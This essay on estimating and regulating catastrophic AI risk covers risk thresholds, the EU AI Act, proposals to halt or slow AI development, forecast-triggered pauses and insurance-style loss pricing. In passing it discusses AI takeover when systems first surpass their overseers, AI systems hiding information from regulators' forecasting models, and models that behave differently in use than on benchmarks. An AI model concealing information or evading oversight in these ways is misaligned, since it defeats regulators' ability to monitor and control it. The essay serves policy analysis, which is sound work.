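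Later evidence suggests that drivers do compensate for safety measures, but usually only in part. In a study of Munich taxis, drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as drivers without them. But in a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. US road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2019. Better roads, medical care and drink-driving laws account for some of that fall, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers cancel out every improvement.

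The AI equivalent of driving faster is releasing more capable models, or giving them more freedom, because the safeguards seem good. If risk grows in proportion to use, a safeguard that removes 65% of the risk would increase total risk only if use rose to more than 2.86 times its previous level. With 50% effectiveness, the same safeguard removes 36% of the risk, and the threshold falls to 1.56 times.

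False confidence makes this worse. Suppose a company believes its safeguards are 90% effective, but they are only 50% effective, and it doubles the use of its models. It will think the risk has fallen from 10% to 7%, when it has risen to 12.8%. Low-tar cigarettes had a similar problem. Machines measured less tar, but smokers took deeper or more frequent puffs, and some switched to these cigarettes instead of quitting. The US National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that the design change had brought no convincing benefit to public health. An AI system that does well on benchmarks but behaves differently in use could mislead people in much the same way.

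Companies may offset better safeguards with more risk, and do so more deliberately than drivers. Many of their safety frameworks let them go ahead once their safeguards are good enough. A company that treated its risk limit as a target would respond to better safeguards by deploying more dangerous models until the risk reached the limit again. Better safeguards would then increase deployment without reducing the residual risk, which would depend on the limit. The extra deployment might still be worthwhile if the AI were useful enough, but a forecast that held deployment fixed would underestimate the risk.

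Strict rules could also push development to places without them. In the example with a 10% baseline, 80% coverage and 90% effectiveness, covered actors account for 8 points of the risk. If some of them moved to places where the same work was twice as dangerous, the rules would do more harm than good once more than about 45% of the covered risk had moved. A smaller move could still cancel much of the benefit. If a quarter of the covered risk moved, the total risk would be about 7.1%, roughly twice the 3.5% that the formula gives when nobody moves.

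Climate policy provides some evidence on how often companies move to avoid regulation. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence in 2019 that the European Union's carbon market had driven European manufacturing to countries with weaker rules, as its critics had predicted it would. But factories had little reason to move, since carbon prices had been low and many factories had received free permits. Training a model abroad may also be easier than moving a steelworks, although a developer would still need a large supply of advanced chips.

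## What a remaining risk implies for decisions

The biosecurity experts' median estimates of annual risk were 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them. A government that accepts these estimates still has to decide what to do about the remaining 0.4%.

The safeguards remove two thirds of the risk, so the remaining third does not make them useless. Seat belts cut a front-seat passenger's chance of dying in a crash by a little under half, and few people refuse to wear one because some risk remains. To call a safeguard useless, someone would have to show that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

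The remaining risk is a sufficient reason to stop AI development only if the benefits don't justify the risk and stopping would reduce it. Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15% even under the US–China deal that the AI Futures Project recommends, but he supports the deal because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

A small remaining risk isn't automatically acceptable. A 0.4% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people means an average of 400 deaths a year. If a cheap measure could halve that chance, leaving it out would be hard to defend.

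### Rules from other industries

The simplest decision rule is a risk threshold, a limit set in advance on how much risk an activity may carry. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of Britain's nuclear regulator. The regulator calls the risk from a plant "unacceptable" if a member of the public has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from it each year, and "broadly acceptable" if the chance is below 1 in a million.

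Between those limits, British operators must reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Critics find this rule vague and think it can make companies too cautious.

Human extinction would kill everyone, so an annual extinction risk is also each person's annual risk of dying from it. In the 2023 project on AI disagreement, the sceptics' median forecast for extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 was 0.12%. Treated as a risk of death and spread evenly over the years, that is about 16 in a million a year, well above the "broadly acceptable" level for British nuclear plants. The concerned group's 20% is about 2,900 in a million a year, or 29 times the "unacceptable" level. A nuclear operator whose plant posed even the sceptics' level of risk would have to keep looking for affordable reductions. The comparison is rough, because the nuclear limits apply to one plant and these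 forecasts cover all AI.

Regulators disagree about where to set limits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable frequencies ranging from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. The scope of a limit also matters. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total permitted risk rose only from about 90 to 100 in a million, although the new limit is more than three times as high as each of the old ones.

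Cost-benefit analysis sets no fixed limit on acceptable risk. The safeguards in the biosecurity survey lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, which prevents 850 expected deaths a year if the epidemic would kill 100,000 people. At $13 million a life, close to the value US regulators use, the safeguards are worth about $11 billion a year. But the survey's figures assume that AI already enables half of non-experts to make influenza. If the chance of that is only 10%, and the safeguards have no benefit otherwise, they are worth about $1.1 billion a year.

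The method works less well for extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares this use of it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. Extinction can seem almost infinitely bad because it prevents all future lives. Counting only people alive today keeps the loss finite, but a 1% chance of extinction still means about 80 million expected deaths. A government could use a probability that nobody can check to justify drastic measures.

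Under a precautionary rule, a government restricts an activity before anyone has proved that it causes harm, and often expects developers to show that it is safe. The government doesn't need a precise probability to apply the rule, but it does need some standard for how well founded a fear must be, because a ban could also have harmful effects that nobody has ruled out.

### From a risk limit to a test

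Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are too unreliable to base a strict rule on. They suggest using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. Developers can test for an ability much more easily than they can measure a risk.

Suppose, for example, that a regulator will accept at most a 0.5% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. In the biosecurity survey, the experts' median estimate of that chance was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and 0.4% if both sets of safeguards were also in place. The regulator could therefore require both sets once AI reached that ability. Companies would test for the ability and would not have to estimate the risk each time.

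A limit of 0.2% would not work, because the experts put the risk at 0.3% even without assuming any particular AI ability. For harms that already exist, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit how much AI increases the risk. Someone then has to decide whether the starting level of risk includes the risk from competitors' models. If it does, each company can argue that its own model adds very little, and all of them can behave recklessly.

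Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Regulators could check the estimates themselves or require outside assessors, but they would need enough expertise to do so.

### Limits proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has proposed one of the strictest limits on acceptable risk. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he took one in ten million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He argued that because extinction is far worse, its acceptable chance should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote the Book on AI* (2025), a summary of a podcast with Russell, also gives the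 one-in-100-million limit as an annual figure.

Russell concluded that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which implies a current risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century.

The nuclear industry has not met the standard that Russell started from, which is one core melt per ten million reactor-years. The actual rate has been about one per 5,000, or 2,000 times as high. Measured only by expected deaths, Russell's limit for AI is also much stricter than what people accept elsewhere. An annual extinction risk of one in 100 million equals about 80 expected deaths a year, while road accidents kill more than a million people a year. Russell could reply that road deaths do not end the human species, and that most of the people exposed to AI risk have had no say in it.

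No developer could currently show that it meets such a limit. For an estimate that low, most of the real risk would come from the chance that the argument behind it was wrong, as Ord and colleagues showed for particle colliders. Enforcing the limit today would therefore effectively ban any system that might plausibly cause extinction. Russell might welcome that, since he signed an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. He has also asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. That would allow looser limits for harms that people could recover from.

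The EU's AI Act has a rule on residual risk for "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in education and employment, but the rule sets no numerical limit. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to reduce risk until what remains, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who should judge this or by what standard. Providers must also reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information for users.

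*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original draft unworkable. It argued for an explicit reasonableness test that weighs costs and benefits, and for more guidance from regulators. Lawmakers later dropped a requirement to reduce risks as far as possible, but the final article still leaves "acceptable" undefined. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Nobody will know for some time how strictly regulators interpret "acceptable".

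### How annual risks add up

A limit on annual risk can permit a large risk over a lifetime. The first three rows of the table use the survey's annual figures, and the last two let the risk change.

| Annual risk | Chance of at least one such epidemic in 30 years |
|---|---|
| 0.3% throughout | 9% |
| 0.4% throughout | 11% |
| 1.25% throughout | 31% |
| Starts at 1.25% and falls by a tenth each year | 11% |
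| Starts at 0.3% and rises by a tenth each year | 39% |

A constant rate is a strong assumption. The experts gave forecasts only for 2028, and by the 2050s both AI and defences against disease will have changed. The rate could fall with better vaccines and earlier detection, or rise if AI gains new abilities or attackers learn to get around safeguards. As the last two rows show, a risk that starts high but falls steadily can add up to much less than one that starts low and grows.

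Uncertainty about the annual risk also affects the long-term risk. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2.4%, and stays the same for 30 years. The average is 1.25%, and applying it every year would give a 31% chance of at least one epidemic over the 30 years. The correct figure is about 27%, because at the higher rate more of the expected epidemics would be repeats, which don't raise the chance of having at least one. Each year without an epidemic would also make the lower rate more likely, so a forecaster should lower the average over time.

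### Thorstad's argument

If the risk of extinction stays high over time, reducing it once achieves less than it might seem to. The philosopher David Thorstad argued this in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), against the view that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important because it would save so many future lives.

In Thorstad's simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and the risk of extinction in each century is always r. The expected value of the future is then:

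v × (1 − r) / r

If r is 20%, the future is worth 4v. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk guarantees this century, worth v, and leaves a future worth 4v after it. The total is 5v, a gain of one century. If r is 1%, the same action raises the value from 99v to 100v, also a gain of one century. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk is therefore worth much less when the risk is high. It gains only a twentieth of a century if r is 20%, compared with a full century if r is 1%.

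The usual reply is that the danger will not last. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid it. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing this century's risk adds 200 centuries to humanity's expected future.

Thorstad accepts that a short dangerous period would restore the high value of reducing risk, but doubts that there is good reason to expect one. The risk would have to fall soon and by a large amount. If it stayed at 20% per century for 20 centuries before falling to 0.1%, removing this century's risk would add only about four centuries to humanity's expected future.

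AI may be more likely than most dangers to pose a high risk for only a limited period, if the risk of a takeover peaks when AI first becomes more capable than its overseers. If people got through that period with AI systems they could trust, those systems might help to control other risks. But developers might have to solve the problem of making AI trustworthy again for each new generation. The case for a limited dangerous period is also weaker for epidemics than for takeover, because dangerous biological knowledge would not disappear.

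Thorstad's argument also implies that if the danger will persist, lasting institutions are worth much more than a temporary rescue. In the simple model with a risk of 20% per century, halving the risk for one century adds half a century's worth of value, while halving it permanently raises the future's value from four centuries' worth to nine. A temporary reduction would still matter because it would protect the people alive now.

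### An international halt

Researchers at MIRI think the remaining risk justifies halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to do this. The coalition would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over many years and there was a consensus that their methods worked.

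The agreement would ban developers from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times that many operations. The coalition would also track AI chips and ban anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Existing models would remain available.

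Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms achieve more with the same computing power. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a permitted training run could achieve what would take 243 times as much computation today.

They admit that the plan has serious drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. But they think superintelligence would threaten freedom more, because it could put unmatched power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people.

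One argument for halting AI development is that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. This is a good argument for drastic action, but a halt is the right choice only if it also leaves less risk than the alternatives, counting the risk that it fails. Suppose the risk is 10% without an agreement to halt, 1% if the halt holds, and 15% if it collapses into a secret race. The halt is then safer as long as its chance of collapse is below about 64%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who supports or opposes a halt is making some judgement of this kind.

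MIRI's earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), rates the risk of losing control as low under a halt and high under the current light-touch approach. It rates the risk of a permanent bad outcome, such as a global dictatorship, as medium under both. These ratings are MIRI's own judgements, without probabilities. MIRI suggests first building an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt AI development if governments decide to. People who think a halt is unnecessary today could still support having that option.

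Others, including the *AI 2040* team, would slow development without stopping it, and use expert-level AI for alignment research. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI for this an "irresponsible gamble", because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may be misaligned themselves. Verifying that countries comply with a slowdown may be less of an obstacle. Felix Choussat's *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that the United States and China do not need futuristic technology to catch cheating, and could give auditors full access to the major AI companies. It is harder to say whether either government would let its rival's auditors in.

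### The cost of delay

Delaying advanced AI could also lead to deaths that it would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths, about 0.07% of the people alive today. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points.

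That is a low threshold for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20%, since the delay would need to remove only about 1/270 of that risk. For someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the delay would have to remove about a fifth of it. People who disagree about the size of the risk can reach opposite conclusions about a delay even if they agree on its downsides. Delay also looks better to people who give weight to future generations and worse to those who expect larger benefits from AI.

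This kind of reasoning supports continuing development with safeguards aimed at the worst dangers. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* argues that more scrutiny of ordinary products, such as AI features in smartphones and word processors, would impose needless costs. It recommends that the government concentrate on threats to national security, mainly from frontier models and military AI. This approach could be compatible with strict rules for a few systems. It depends on officials being able to tell in advance which systems are dangerous, and on safeguards working well enough to justify the extra risk.

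LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes a strategy it calls "radical optionality". Governments would avoid overregulation for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need later. This is cheaper than halting AI development and could make a halt possible. But governments could still fail to use these powers in time.

### Policies that do not rest on a probability

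In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to prevent shocks from causing harm and to recover when they do. They favour "no regret" policies, which would help however AI turns out. Examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government.

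They also have a moral reason for not relying on risk estimates. They argue that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 10%. They add that everyone knows dangers such as nuclear war are possible, whereas further research might show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero, so they want governments to pay for research that would reduce the uncertainty.

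They oppose nonproliferation policies, which keep powerful AI in the hands of a few actors. Their later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, so restrictions would delay others by only a few months. Resilience would protect people wherever an attack came from. For years, automated tools have been better than humans at finding software flaws. Anyone could download many of them, but defenders used the same tools to fix their systems.

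The essay acknowledges that building resilience is difficult. Earlier changes in cybersecurity were painful, and at one point 15-year-olds could take down major websites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. Resilience also needs many agencies to cooperate over a long time, which the US government is bad at.

Some of their opponents expect AI to change too fast for this approach. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a profound jump in AI abilities is likely within two to ten years, and disputes the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. Scher and colleagues add that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour attackers, so defence could fail even with good preparation.

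The policies depend on probability more than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A "no regret" policy still costs money, and deciding how much to spend on disease surveillance requires some idea of how likely an epidemic is. They also cautiously recommend measures such as open model releases, while accepting that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. This is reasonable only for someone who thinks such an AI is unlikely to arrive soon or trusts governments to change course in time.

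Many of the proposed measures, such as DNA screening and incident reports, should appeal to people who disagree with their proponents about the danger. RAND adds a competitive reason to manage AI's risks, since a country that adopts AI later but manages those risks better could gain more than one that adopts it first.

### Regulation triggered by forecasts

Some researchers want governments to use risk estimates more directly. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to each frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the company went ahead with its plans.

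If the probability passed a set level, the government would pause the work and order a human audit. The company could resume only after the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed lower for a fixed period. This rule could let regulators act before a dangerous ability appeared in a test.

The forecasts would have to be very specific. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The forecasting models estimate the chance that, by June 2029, at least a million people die in an incident in which access to GPT-7 played a substantial part. The estimate assumes that the release goes ahead because otherwise the models might give a low probability simply because the regulator was likely to step in.

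According to Abaluck's analysis, the best language models forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but not as well as superforecasters. Abaluck would therefore include human superforecasters alongside the models until the models catch up, and would test the models on more frequent events, such as security incidents and benchmark results. Those tests would show whether inside information helps. A good record on such events would not show that either models or people can forecast a catastrophe.

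Abaluck says that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would require immediate action, but doesn't set a threshold for a pause. One option Abaluck mentions for combining risks is to use the highest individual probability, but this can understate the total risk. If the threshold were 1% and five independent disasters each had a 0.9% chance, that rule would not trigger a pause, although the chance of at least one disaster would be 4.4%.

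Companies or their AI systems might hide information from the forecasting models. Abaluck proposes heavy penalties for companies and a mix of forecasting models from different developers, but accepts that regulators probably can't prevent all concealment by AI. A high forecast probability of catastrophe if work continues would show that something should change, but choosing between a pause and better safeguards requires an estimate of the risk under each.

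### Pricing disasters that have not happened

A probability also doesn't measure how far a disaster's damage would exceed the threshold in the question. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) suggests borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government agreed to share the cost of extreme terrorist attacks with private insurers. The Treasury has collected data from insurers every year since 2016, and it now requires them to estimate the losses from a hypothetical attack.

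In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. Insurers estimate the property damage, economic losses and disability claims, and how much they and the government would each pay. In an earlier scenario involving nuclear power plants, the losses exceeded $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90% respond. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

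An AI version would ask insurers to price disasters such as an AI-assisted cyberattack on hospitals and banks. Writing the scenarios could itself help planners notice weaknesses they could fix. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts cannot assign probabilities to disasters they have never imagined, and that people tend to infer future risks only from past ones. Regularly inventing new scenarios would be one way to fill the gap that Murray and colleagues left when they set the "leak" term in their cyber model to zero.

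The estimates would give only the size of a loss, so they would complement forecasts of its probability. If a scenario would cost $200 billion and forecasters gave it a 1% chance each year, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the damage would save an average of $1 billion a year, even if the disaster remained just as likely.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit acknowledge that an AI disaster could be global and set off other disasters, which would make it much harder to price than a plane crash in Virginia. Insurers have no way to price extinction. The method suits severe but survivable disasters, and even for those, insurers cover only part of the harm.

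One reader of the proposal objected that insurers had already refused to cover AI risk because they could not quantify it. But the exercise would only require insurers to estimate the damage from an event that someone else had described. They could do that without selling a policy or knowing how likely the event was.
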